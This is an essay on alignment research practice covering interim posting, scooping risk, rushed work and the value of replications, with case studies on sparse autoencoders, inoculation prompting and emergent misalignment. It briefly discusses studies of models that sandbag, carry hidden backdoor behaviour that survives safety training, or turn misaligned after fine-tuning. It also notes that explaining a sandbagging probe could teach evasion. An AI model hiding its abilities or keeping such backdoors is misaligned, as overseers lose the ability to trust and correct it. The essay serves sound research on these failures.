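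Suppose that Group A has its main result after two months but needs six for a full paper. Two rivals are after the same result, and each has a 5 percent chance of publishing it in any given month. If Group A says nothing until its paper is ready, each rival has six chances to publish first, which makes twelve in all. The risk of being scooped is

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46 percent

If Group A posts the result after two months, the rivals have only four chances between them:

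1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 19 percent

These hypothetical rivals pose an unusually high risk. With a single rival who has a 1 percent chance each month of publishing the same result, posting early would reduce the risk of being scooped from about 6 percent to 2 percent. Clancy's estimate of 2.5 percent per project suggests that most projects are closer to this case, so posting early to establish priority makes sense mainly on crowded topics.

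The sum leaves out several things, most importantly that the post may change what the rivals do. After posting, Group A still needs four months to finish its paper, and the table adds the chance that a rival publishes a full paper before then.

| What happens after two months | A rival is first with the main result | A rival is first with a full paper |
|---|---|---|
| Group A does not post | 46 percent | 46 percent |
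| Group A posts, and the rivals carry on as before | 19 percent | 46 percent |
| Group A posts, and one rival changes topic | 19 percent | 34 percent |
| Group A posts, and both rivals become twice as likely to publish each month | 19 percent | 65 percent |

In the last row, the post protects Group A's claim to the main result but makes the group much more likely to publish its paper second. Nobody seems to have measured whether posts speed rivals up more often than they deter them.

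The calculation also uses the same risk of being scooped for every month. If all three groups started from the same paper, a rival is unlikely to publish in the first two months and much more likely to publish later, so the post would help more than calculated. It would help less if readers did not count a forum post as publishing first, and it could do harm if the result were wrong.

### Sharkey's retrospective

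In a comment under the 2022 report, written after both 2023 papers had come out, Sharkey guessed that the report had advanced superposition research by 0.1 to 4 months. He was reasonably happy with that.

The guess is hard to check. Anthropic was already training sparse autoencoders, so it probably gained little. People elsewhere replicated the report's results and built on them, and may have gained more. But a post can be worthwhile even if it saves each reader only a little time. If three people spend a week writing one, that takes 15 working days. The post saves more time than that if eight readers each save a tenth of a month, or about two working days.

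Sharkey also defended Conjecture's then policy of publishing quick, rough results and putting impact ahead of rigour, which he thought had been criticised unfairly. He thought the two 2023 papers partly vindicated the policy, because two teams had been able to explore different directions in parallel, and he noted that some of the benefits only become visible after a long time. This is a fair point about one successful post, but to judge the policy we would also have to count the rough posts that led nowhere or misled people.

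He mainly regretted misleading people about how many features the language model might contain. On artificial data, dead features began to appear when the dictionary was larger than the true number of features. The researchers found no dead features in the language model, even in their largest dictionaries, so they reasoned that activations only 256 numbers long might contain more than 100,000 features, or about 400 for each number. If so, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training them.

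They called this "very weak, tentative evidence" and suggested other explanations, such as noise in the data. Sharkey thought many people read too much into the figure anyway. He later suspected that the autoencoders had not trained long enough. His mistake with the penalty may also have contributed, since a weak penalty tends to keep features alive.

Sharkey thought he could have avoided the misunderstanding by leaving out either the language model results or the number. Leaving out the number seems better. Readers had little use for a number that its authors did not trust, but they learned from the language model results that the method still had problems there.

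### What rushing does to quality

Interim posts are one response to the fear of being scooped. Another is to finish the whole project sooner. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, the companion study to their work on scooping, examined what this does to the quality of research. In their model, a scientist decides how long to let a project mature before she publishes. She chooses the time m that maximises

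e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂]

P is the project's potential, or how much it would matter if done perfectly. Q(m) is the quality of the work, which improves with time, though each month adds less than the last. The first factor reduces the value of later results. In the brackets, π is the chance that she publishes first, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the shares of the project's value she gets as credit for coming first and second. If the two shares are equal, π drops out and she only has to weigh quality against delay. If the share for coming first is much larger, every extra month also puts credit at risk, so she stops sooner.

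Because promising projects attract more competitors, the model predicts that scientists will rush their most important projects the most and do their worst work on them.

Hill and Stein tested this on 20,434 structures in the Protein Data Bank, nearly 80 percent of them from ordinary university and industry laboratories. They estimated each project's potential by predicting its citations from facts scientists could know beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from. They measured quality by combining three technical scores that the archive calculates or checks itself, so authors cannot inflate them. They then compared ordinary laboratories' projects at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. About 6 percent of the low-potential projects were part of a race, and the rate was 4 percentage points higher for the high-potential projects. Scientists finished the high-potential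 projects about two and a half months faster, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

### Is competition the cause?

Promising proteins might simply be harder to solve. But when Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the structure, which is a good predictor of difficulty, the quality gap shrank by only about 10 percent. Careless scientists might also be drawn to promising proteins. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the gap shrank by about a quarter, so this explains some of it at most. (The difference in speed became too imprecise to be sure of.)

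A better test uses the structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose task was to solve and share the structures of many different proteins. They published papers on only about a fifth of their structures and had less reason to care about priority. The quality of their structures also fell as the proteins' potential rose, but much less than it did for other teams, which suggests that promising proteins aren't just harder to solve. Hill and Stein estimate from this difference that competition lowers the quality of the most promising projects by about 0.4 standard deviations. They consider the estimate conservative because the structural genomics groups may have competed a little too.

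Hill and Stein also used the fact that human proteins attract more competition than those of other species, probably because of their medical uses. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be part of a race. A difference of that size was associated with about two months' less work and 0.2 standard deviations lower quality. This is evidence about competition only if human proteins don't differ in other ways that affect quality. They were slightly simpler on the available measures, which should have made them easier to solve well.

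Finally, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results, and told a random half that another team was probably working on the same thing. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those who expected none. They also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4 percent lower on an index of six precautions such as repeating key experiments. In a larger version with more than 8,000 replies, researchers in nine other fields, from ecology to optics, also said they would finish sooner if they expected a rival, but none of the fields was machine learning.

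The archive shows what researchers did, but it is harder to rule out that other differences between projects explain the results. The experiment avoids that problem, though it measures only what people say they would do. Both suggest that competition makes structural biologists rush, so the evidence for that is fairly strong. The effect on care was small in the survey, however, and its size in alignment research is harder to estimate.

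### When rushing does little harm

How much a rushed result matters depends on whether others can build on it. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, who published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species in 1960. If he had published a year earlier with half as many species, somebody else could have added the rest without repeating his work. By contrast, scientists who want to improve a rough protein structure usually have to grow new crystals and start almost from scratch. Later teams eventually made up about three quarters of the quality lost to racing, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that redoing structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971.

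An interim post with working code lets the next group test another model without repeating the first experiment. But if a group rushes out a faulty benchmark, everyone who has used it may have to rerun their experiments.

The structural genomics groups also show that scientists can release early and still do good work. On average, they released their structures more than a year sooner than other scientists, largely because they seldom wrote a paper first. Their proteins were somewhat simpler, but on the promising ones they still did better work than scientists who were racing. An alignment group could release its data and code when an experiment is done and write the paper later.

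Structural biologists once had an informal rule that gave scientists credit for unfinished work. A team that had grown crystals of a protein would announce it, and others usually left that team to solve the structure. In Hill and Stein's model this is efficient, because luck matters most in getting started, and once one team has started, a second adds nothing. The rule broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained.

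If alignment researchers treated interim posts this way, Group A could post after two months and then take its time. But a second team is more useful in alignment, where a promising first experiment may still turn out to be misleading. The rule would also encourage groups to post very rough results to claim topics. Darwin made a similar complaint about biology, where the custom of attaching the first describer's name to a species rewarded "hasty and careless work".

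### Early preprints in machine learning

Researchers have studied preprints more closely than forum posts because they can compare arXiv dates with conference decisions. According to *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), authors had put more than a quarter of ICML 2023 submissions on arXiv before the deadline, and more than half before receiving reviews.

*Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,486 ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2022 that were on arXiv before the review deadline with similar submissions that were not. ICLR was about 10 percentage points more likely to accept the early papers. But they also received about twice as many citations in their first three years online, which suggests authors tend to post their better papers early.

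Elazar and colleagues used citations to correct for differences in quality. They subtracted the early papers' advantage in being highly cited from their advantage in being accepted. For example, if early papers were 10 points more likely to be accepted and 8 points more likely to be highly cited, early posting would account for only 2 points. They did the calculation in nine ways, with different definitions of "highly cited". The remaining effect was under 4 points in seven of them, and in four it was too small to distinguish from zero.

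This method works only if early posting does not itself bring citations, but groups that post early to claim an idea hope that it does. Critics call it flag-planting when one group posts an idea and collects the credit while another group with the same idea waits for its reviews. Elazar and colleagues knew of no study demonstrating flag-planting and doubted that it was widespread. But because they assume it has little effect, their results can't show whether an early preprint takes credit from a rival. If it does, they subtracted too much, and early posting helps acceptance more than they estimated.

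Other studies disagree about the best time to post. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) found that the earlier an ICLR submission had appeared on arXiv, the more likely it was to be accepted. In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025), papers that appeared at or after submission did about 6 percentage points better than those that appeared earlier. Neither pattern shows that timing matters, although the 2025 paper treats its result as an effect of timing. If a paper has been online for months, its authors may have finished it early and improved it, or another conference may have already rejected it.

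An early preprint can also reveal the authors' names to reviewers who are not supposed to know them. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv*, surveyed reviewers at ICML and at a smaller conference on economics and computation. More than a third admitted to searching online for a paper they were reviewing. Knowing the names could lead reviewers to favor well-known groups. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) found that at ICLR 2020, preprints were associated with better results for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell as a group, but not clearly for anyone else. With five years of data, Elazar and colleagues found no significant difference between better-known and lesser-known authors, though their estimates for each group were imprecise.

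ACL used to forbid authors to post preprints from a month before the deadline until review ended, partly to protect anonymity. It dropped the rule in January 2024. NeurIPS and ICML already allowed early posting when Rastogi and colleagues wrote. A group that fears being scooped therefore has less reason than before to worry that posting early will break a conference's rules.

Posting a preprint may not be enough to find others working on the same problem, however. Rastogi and colleagues asked ICML reviewers whether they had come across their assigned papers outside the review process. About 11 percent had for preprints from the ten top-ranked institutions, compared with 7 percent for other preprints, even though the conference had matched reviewers to papers on their own subjects. A forum post may work better in alignment, where many people read the same few sites, but a group that wants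 to reach particular people should probably write to them as well.

### Laboratories' informal notes

Some laboratories regularly publish unfinished work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted its first progress update in April 2024, and Anthropic's team publishes a series called *Circuits Updates*. In the January 2025 edition, Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as if a colleague were sharing them for a few minutes at a lab meeting. Some items are early versions of work the team expects to publish, and others are minor points it will probably never turn into a paper.

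One item in that edition lists the settings the team used to train sparse autoencoders, as a starting point for outside groups. The team had not tested every choice separately, which reviewers of a paper might have asked for. But outside groups could immediately try its methods, including a small penalty on inactive features that the team had found extremely helpful against dead features.

The first version of the item mistakenly gave the range for some of the autoencoder's starting weights as 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the length of the activation. With activations 4,096 numbers long, anyone who copied the formula would have started with those weights 64 times too small. The team corrected the formula and added a notice describing the mistake, which is more useful than a silent correction because readers who have already copied the formula can learn of the error.

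People will link to a single result or quote it elsewhere, and readers who find it that way may miss a warning at the top of the page. Conjecture put "Interim research report" in its report's title and hedged the feature count in the sentence that gave it, yet Sharkey still thought people took the number too seriously. Authors can probably do more by choosing which numbers to leave out than by adding another warning.

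Unreviewed work is also less useful if readers don't trust it. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) argues that the future of preprints depends on servers and researchers keeping standards high enough to deserve readers' trust. It notes that major machine learning venues have already restricted position papers because submission quality was falling.

### Reasons to withhold results

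The most common reason to wait is that the result might be wrong, and a correction may not reach everyone who read the original claim. A short delay for checking can add little to the risk of being scooped. In the example with two rivals, if Group A waits another two weeks so that a colleague can rerun the main experiment, its risk rises from 19 to about 23 percent.

A result can also be misused. If Group A explains how its probe detects sandbagging, a developer who wants to hide a model's abilities learns what to avoid. The danger is greater when the result is a new way around a model's safeguards. In that case, a group can tell the developer first and publish the details once there is a fix.

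Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, because a result may reveal how they train their models or what an unreleased model can do. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company is withholding a result for safety or for competitive advantage.

A group that only wants to prove when it had a result can publish a cryptographic hash of its draft, a short code that nobody can turn back into the text. When the group later releases the draft, anyone can check that it matches the hash, which shows that the group did not copy a rival's later paper. But the hash doesn't establish priority or help other researchers, because the result is still not public.

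The main argument against secrecy is that other people repeat the work. Hill and Stein mention unpublished dead ends as one source of waste. Suppose an approach takes a month to fail and five groups will try it one after another. If the first group spends two days writing up the failure, the other four can save up to four months in total. The first group gains little from writing the post, which may be why people seldom do it. But it also risks little, because rivals are unlikely to race to publish a failure.

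A post about a failed approach can mislead readers if the approach failed only because of the group's own mistake. Conjecture's discouraging results on a language model, for example, could have persuaded readers to give up on sparse autoencoders, which Cunningham's team later got to work. A post about a failure should therefore include the settings and, if possible, the code, so that readers can judge whether the method was tested fairly.

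## When is an independent replication on other models still worth doing?

After being scooped, Group A could still finish its sandbagging experiments to test Group B's claim on a different open model. Whether that is worth doing depends on what could still be wrong with Group B's result and whether Group A's experiments would reveal it.

### Rerunning, rebuilding and testing elsewhere

People use "replication" for several different checks. If Group C wants to check Group B's paper, it could rerun Group B's code, write its own probe from the description in the paper, or test the claim on another model or set of questions.

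| What Group C does | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns Group B's code on the same model | The code does produce the published numbers | Group B left something out of the release, or the result depends on chance or on the computer set-up |
| Writes its own code for the same model | The result probably doesn't come from a bug in Group B's code | The description is incomplete, or one of the groups made a mistake |
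| Tests the claim on other models or data | The claim holds more widely | The claim has limits, or the new test doesn't suit the new model |

Rerunning the original code is the easiest check, but it repeats any mistake in that code. If Group B accidentally trained its probe on some of the test questions, Group C will get the same excellent score. Group C would probably avoid the mistake if it wrote its own code.

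Group C can learn the most by testing another model, but if the probe doesn't work there, the group can't tell whether the models differ or its own code is broken. It can narrow this down by first getting its code to work on Group B's model. That isn't always possible in alignment, because many of the best-known results come from company models whose internals outsiders can't access.

### Nanda's replication of *Towards Monosemanticity*

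Bricken and colleagues invited several outside researchers to comment on their paper, and published a summary of Neel Nanda's replication alongside it. Nanda gave the full account in a forum post, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*. He rebuilt the method on a different model, a public one-layer language model with 2,048 MLP neurons, four times as many as Anthropic's. It was trained on web text and Python code rather than the Pile. His dictionary had 16,384 features, or eight per neuron, the same ratio as in Anthropic's main dictionary.

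He trained the sparse autoencoder on 2 billion tokens, a quarter of what Anthropic used, in about 12 hours on a single graphics card. His first few attempts failed because the penalty was too high and almost every feature died. Replacing the MLP layer's activations with the final autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 92 percent of the layer's contribution to the language model's predictions, while replacing them with their average preserved 25 percent.

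Nanda looked at eight features and thought six were interpretable. One responded to headlines and other text in title case, and another to phrases such as "and I". He said he hadn't studied this rigorously. If the eight were a random sample, the true share of interpretable features could plausibly be between about 35 and 97 percent.

Even so, the sample tells us something about superposition. Nanda chose the eight from the roughly 40 percent of features that were active reasonably often, which is about 6,600 features. If three quarters of those are interpretable, the layer has about 4,900 interpretable features, more than twice its number of neurons. At 35 percent it would still have about 2,300, slightly more than its 2,048 neurons. (This assumes that the features are really different from one another and that Nanda judged them correctly.)

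The other 60 percent of features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and Nanda couldn't interpret them. In Anthropic's main dictionary, only 7 percent were in this rare cluster. Nanda suspected the gap came from his way of resetting dead features, which was simpler than Anthropic's. But he had also changed the language model, its training text and the amount of data used to train the autoencoder, so his results can't show which of these differences mattered.

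Nanda also added to the argument about whether an autoencoder should use the same weights to detect a feature and to rebuild the activation, as Cunningham's team had done. Suppose two features have directions 60 degrees apart, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), and only the second is active, at strength 1. An autoencoder that detects the first feature along its own direction measures 0.5, although that feature is absent. Subtracting an offset of 0.5 removes this error but makes the autoencoder underestimate the first feature when it is present. Measuring along (1, −0.58) instead gives 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. The best direction for detecting a feature can therefore differ from the direction that represents it. Nanda's autoencoder was free to use different weights, and its two directions for a typical feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical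 directions.

Nanda acknowledged a bug that may have affected these results. Each feature's direction has to stay at length 1, but his code only removed the part of each update parallel to the direction and never reset the length. The remaining perpendicular part still makes the direction slightly longer, so the lengths could drift. The summary in Anthropic's paper leaves out both the bug and the number of features he checked.

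He released two trained autoencoders, a tutorial and his training code, which he called very rough. Two commenters on the forum post could then use the autoencoders without first spending 12 hours training one. One studied the rare features, and the other measured how much the frequent features overlapped.

Nanda's replication is good evidence that Anthropic's main result did not depend on its code or language model. The replication was not fully independent, because Anthropic had discussed early results with Nanda and its researchers advised him on training.

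### When agreement misleads

Conjecture, Cunningham's team, Anthropic and Nanda all used the same kind of penalty, which adds up the strengths of the active features. To see what it does, suppose that a feature's true strength is 2 and that the penalty has a weight of 1. If the autoencoder uses strength x, its loss is

(2 − x)² + x

The slope of this curve is 2x − 3, so the loss is lowest at x = 1.5. The autoencoder does better by underestimating the feature than by getting it right. With a penalty weight of α, it takes α/2 off every strength, and any feature weaker than that disappears. If the true strength is 0.4 and α is 1, the best choice is 0. Two teams could therefore agree that a feature is absent from a sentence when both of their autoencoders had removed it. (This is the simplest case, in which features don't overlap.)

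The penalty may also affect which features an autoencoder finds. Bricken and colleagues were surprised to find hundreds of features for the word "the", such as one for "the" in physics. They thought the language model probably represented some of these combinations of word and context separately, but acknowledged that the penalty might favour them because one combined feature is penalised less than two general ones.

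Conjecture's interim report proposed comparing dictionaries to check whether they were right. Its researchers reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but there is "only one way to be right", so two dictionaries that agree are probably both right. This works if the errors are random, but two autoencoders with the same bias can agree because of it. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic compared features across two copies of their language model and found a median correlation of 0.72 between each feature and its closest match, against 0.46 for neurons. They conceded in a note that the method itself might be producing the same features each time.

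Nanda's rare features may be an example. The same direction determined when nearly all of them fired, and a second autoencoder with a different random start learned almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. Nanda took this as a sign that the direction was something real in the language model. A commenter suggested that these features were dying. The penalty pushes a useless feature to fire as rarely as possible, and there may be one best direction for hardly ever firing. Nanda found this fairly persuasive. If it is correct, the two autoencoders learned nearly the same direction for features that do nothing.

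More replications with the same penalty would not have exposed these problems, but a different kind of autoencoder might have. Many later designs limit the number of active features directly, which avoids the shrinkage. Researchers still used SAEs in 2026, but much of their attention had moved to cross-layer transcoders, which *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes as descendants of SAEs. A cross-layer transcoder reads the activations at one layer and predicts what the MLPs in that layer and later ones will add, so researchers can follow a computation through the model.

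### How much a second positive result adds

Suppose we think a claim is as likely to be true as false. A test gives a positive result 80 percent of the time if the claim is true and 20 percent of the time if it is false, so each positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four. After one positive result, the odds are 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 percent. After a second positive result from an independent test, they are 16 to 1, or 94 percent.

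Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the second test merely repeats the first one's outcome, for example because both have the same flaw. After a positive first result, the chance of another is

- if the claim is true: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9
- if the claim is false: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

The second result is now only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. It raises the odds that the claim is true from 4:1 to 6:1, and the probability from 80 to 86 percent.

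| After one positive result | Second test is positive | Second test is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Second test is independent | 94 percent | 50 percent |
| Second test has a 50 percent chance of repeating the first | 86 percent | 50 percent |

A negative result is equally strong evidence in both rows. If the second test had repeated the first, it would have been positive, so a negative one must have come from the half of cases in which it was independent. But a partly dependent test is only half as likely as an independent one to give a negative result. A group that wants its replication to be informative should therefore change whatever is most likely to be wrong with the original, even if that means leaving other things the same.

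A failure is much less informative if the test was weak. Suppose a second, independent test uses poor tools and succeeds 30 percent of the time when the claim is true and 10 percent when it is false. If it fails, the probability that the claim is true drops only from 80 percent to 76 percent.

### Inoculation prompting on other data and models

The two groups that introduced inoculation prompting disagreed about mixed data, in which only some examples show the unwanted behaviour. Tan's group had trained a model on equal amounts of insecure code, with a trigger in the prompt, and secure code, without the trigger. Telling the model to misbehave only when it saw an unusual token, which described the whole dataset, protected well against learning the trigger. Telling it only that it had a malicious behaviour was much less effective. A member of the group expected this to be a general problem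 with instructions that fit only some of the examples.

Wichers and colleagues had got a different result. They trained models on half correct and half cheating solutions, and asked for cheating in every prompt. This worked with all three instructions they tried on one small model and with the only one they tried on another. Nevan Wichers suggested follow-up experiments to resolve the conflict. The groups had used different models and different unwanted behaviours, and in Tan's data the trigger also indicated which half an example came from. An obvious next step would be to train one model on both datasets with both kinds of instruction.

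*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) instead uses the inoculation prompt only on examples that contain the unwanted trait, and gives clean examples neutral, unrelated or opposite prompts. The paper tests this on six pairs of traits and argues that it preserves the wanted trait and leaves fewer prompts that bring back the unwanted one. The method could help developers who can tell which examples are bad, but it doesn't explain why the two groups' results differed.

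Wichers also changed his mind about whether asking for cheating makes a model worse at following instructions in general. He first found no such harm in a single training run on correct code. When he later repeated the test, he again found no harm with code, but he did find it with clean examples from Reddit.

Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke, who also helped develop a later method, did the most thorough re-examination. They reran seven set-ups from the two original papers on inoculation prompting and found a confound. If every training prompt starts with the same sentence, such as an inoculation prompt, the model may learn to behave in the new way mainly when it sees that sentence. When the developer removes the sentence, the unwanted behaviour may weaken partly because the prompt has changed, whatever the sentence asked for. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) later tested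 inoculation prompting on more models.

To check this, the researchers trained models with irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about Venus. These noticeably weakened at least one trait in five of the seven set-ups, though in the Spanish and capital letters set-up they made the traits generalise better, for no obvious reason. Inoculation prompts also often weakened traits that the developer wanted to keep. When the researchers reworded the prompt in thousands of ways, the wanted traits recovered at least partly in most set-ups, but the unwanted ones often did too.

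They concluded that the confound explains part of the effect, and that its share varies a lot between set-ups. Inoculation itself still seemed to be the main cause when the method worked well. The weak results that Wichers and colleagues got from unrelated instructions support this.

Riché and Warncke had only one training run for each result, and their attempt at the programming experiment was inconclusive. In the Reddit debating experiment, their untrained model scored 0.32 for persuasiveness, while Wichers and colleagues had measured about 0.08. Training then made their model less persuasive, though it had made the original model more persuasive. They suspected small differences in how they prompted the model. Without the original scores, they might not have noticed that they were running a rather different experiment.

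The later paper covers nine set-ups and five model families. It replaces the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes the model show the unwanted trait during training and that the developer then removes. Inoculation prompting did reasonably well on average, but its results varied greatly. It was among the worst methods in three set-ups where the prompt couldn't produce the unwanted trait. In one, the model had been trained to refuse requests for hate speech. In another, the unwanted trait was writing in a cipher the model didn't yet know.

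This fits the explanation that both original groups gave, since a prompt that changes nothing leaves the model with just as much to learn. But the confidence intervals are wide, and Riché and colleagues had a new method to promote. Daniel Tan is an author of both this paper and one of the originals, so this paper is more useful as evidence about other models than as an independent check on his group's judgement.

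Other researchers have studied whether the unwanted behaviour comes back. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models inoculated with one prompt gave misaligned answers 6 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent without inoculation. A different inoculation prompt reduced this to 2 percent, but some test prompts raised it to 13 percent. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examined two behaviours in two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. The prompts that best brought back a behaviour put the model in an internal state similar to its state during inoculation. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the model still has the behaviour and shows it in fewer situations.

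These replications were worth doing because developers who read only the original papers would have had too simple a view of inoculation prompting. It often reduces an unwanted behaviour under ordinary prompts, on several kinds of model. But it works poorly when the inoculation prompt can't elicit the behaviour, and it can suppress behaviour the developer wants.

### Emergent misalignment on twelve open models

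The original study of emergent misalignment found it after training OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated this on GPT-4o and tried it on 12 open models from four families. They trained each open model separately on insecure and secure code, using two random seeds for each. They counted a model as consistently misaligned only if the insecure version did significantly worse than the secure version with both seeds.

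GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models did so consistently. They were among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned with one seed but not the other, so a team that trained each model once could have reported from two to five successes.

Schreiber and Goldstein also changed the test. The original's headline figure came from eight questions that its authors picked because the answers were interesting. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to those questions 20 percent of the time, against 6 percent for 48 questions chosen in advance. The new test has 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and a language model scores the completions. When both the models and the test change, a failure to replicate could come from either. The new test did detect misalignment in GPT-4o, but it could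 still miss weaker cases.

Small models can also become misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and others in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, but a rate of about 42 percent after training on bad medical advice. Size seems to matter for insecure code in particular, and other data can cause emergent misalignment in much smaller models.

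They also argue that the misalignment comes from training for too long. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, stopping earlier could have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the coding skill the model was learning. Their title may overstate the result, though. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points to an appendix in which early stopping removed the misalignment from one model but only suppressed it in another.

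### Rhyme planning on small models

In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model had features for "rabbit" active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. Anthropic could change the rhyme by swapping those features for others, but only if it made the swap at the line break. The swap is better evidence of planning than the active features alone, because it changed a word that came several words later.

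Jacopin tried this on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using public transcoders and one consumer graphics card. In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, the swap worked at only one position, as in the original. But that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme, where a swap can change the next word without any planning. Random features usually had their largest effect there too. At the line break, the swap had no effect on the rhyme.

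In an earlier paper, Jacopin had described similar results as replicating Anthropic's. In both cases the swap worked at only one position, but the positions differed, and so they support different conclusions. Before starting a replication, a group should write down which part of the original result supports the claim, because it is easy to match some other part and call that a success.

He reads his result as a limit on Anthropic's claim rather than a refutation. Anthropic found its features by tracing back from a finished line. The tools for this don't exist for the public transcoders, so he searched for features that make a rhyme word more likely. That search could miss a feature that represents a plan, so he also copied the model's entire activation at the line break from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without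 the copied activation. The difference is too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

Jacopin reports that Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen did find rhyme planning in Qwen3 models, and that they argue it emerges as models get larger. If they are right, his failure to find it and their success are more informative together than either would be alone, because they suggest the model size at which planning begins.

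A third replication shows how much can depend on details a paper leaves out. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* paper reported that standard safety training failed to remove a hidden harmful behaviour from a model. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the set-up on two Llama models from Meta. The outcome depended on the model and on how the researchers trained in the behaviour, sometimes in the opposite direction to the original. The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that updates a model's weights, also seemed to matter, but they couldn't tell from the original paper which one Anthropic had used.

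### Do AI agents make replication cheap?

Replications on small models already needed little computing. Nanda used one graphics card for half a day. The larger requirement was the time of someone who could write the code, notice that almost every feature had died, and work out why. AI agents can now do some of this work.

*RECLAIM* (2026) measures how often agents reproduce the claims of machine learning papers. The best agent tested, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, succeeded for 41 percent of papers that came with code, data and trained weights, 27 percent when it had to train the model itself, and 12 percent when there was no code. Stronger models are available, so these figures probably understate what agents can do. The pattern is still informative, because the agent was worst at rebuilding a method from its description, which is a much better check than rerunning the existing code.

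*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) notes a similar weakness. The paper removes results figures from 100 papers to create 310 tasks in which an agent must reproduce the missing figure. It argues that agents have trained mostly on well-specified problems, while a replicator has to explore to work out details that a paper omits. It also cites evidence that the best agents are good at the engineering but struggle with many of the scientific parts.

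Agents can also test a claim on other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to counter ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used. This tested the agents' own methods, but similar agents could presumably run someone else's method on ten models as easily as on one.

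An agent's success in reproducing a claim is much more informative than its failure. Suppose a claim has an 80 percent chance of being sound, and an agent reproduces 41 percent of sound claims and 5 percent of unsound ones. If the agent succeeds, the probability that the claim is sound rises to 97 percent. If it fails, the probability falls only to 71 percent, because agents often fail on sound claims too. If the agent reproduces only 12 percent of sound claims, a failure lowers the probability only to 79 percent. (The 5 percent is invented, and the 41 and 12 percent come from *RECLAIM*, whose figures cover all papers, not only sound ones.) So it would be unfair to call a paper unreliable because an agent couldn't reproduce it.

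As agents improve, reruns may become routine. A group could have an agent rerun its code from a clean start before posting, and find missing files before readers do. People would then get little credit for a rerun, and their time would be better spent on decisions that agents still handle badly, such as which claims matter enough to test, what control would rule out a confound, and whether a different result is a failed replication or the result of a different experiment. Riché and Warncke's main contribution, for example, was the idea of training with a sentence about Venus, and an agent could have run that training for them.

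Easy replications can also give a false sense of security. If ten teams use the same AI agent, it may misread an ambiguous method the same way each time, and their results would then count for much less than ten independent ones. Access also remains a problem, because neither people nor agents outside a company can open its models.

### When a replication adds little

A replication adds little when similar ones already exist. If a result holds on five small open models trained on similar text, it will probably hold on a sixth, and readers will already expect that. A much larger model, or one trained differently, is a better choice.

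A replication also adds little if it keeps the part of the original that people doubt. In 2023, training another autoencoder with the same penalty could show that the method worked on another model, but not whether the penalty was distorting the features. This would be even less useful today because researchers have moved on to other designs.

The group learns little from a failed replication if it can't show that its test can detect the effect at all. This is a good reason to run the test first on a model where the effect is known to exist, as Schreiber and Goldstein did with GPT-4o. A vague claim causes a similar problem. If Group B had claimed only that probes "can" detect sandbagging, no number of failures on other models would contradict that claim.

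Finally, a replication's result may not affect what anyone does. Before starting, a group can write down what it would conclude from a success or a failure, and who would act differently in each case. Group A's result would matter to developers who want to use Group B's probe, because they need to know whether it works on more than one model and nobody else has tested that yet. A group that starts the same experiment a year later, after several others have published theirs, should probably choose a different experiment.
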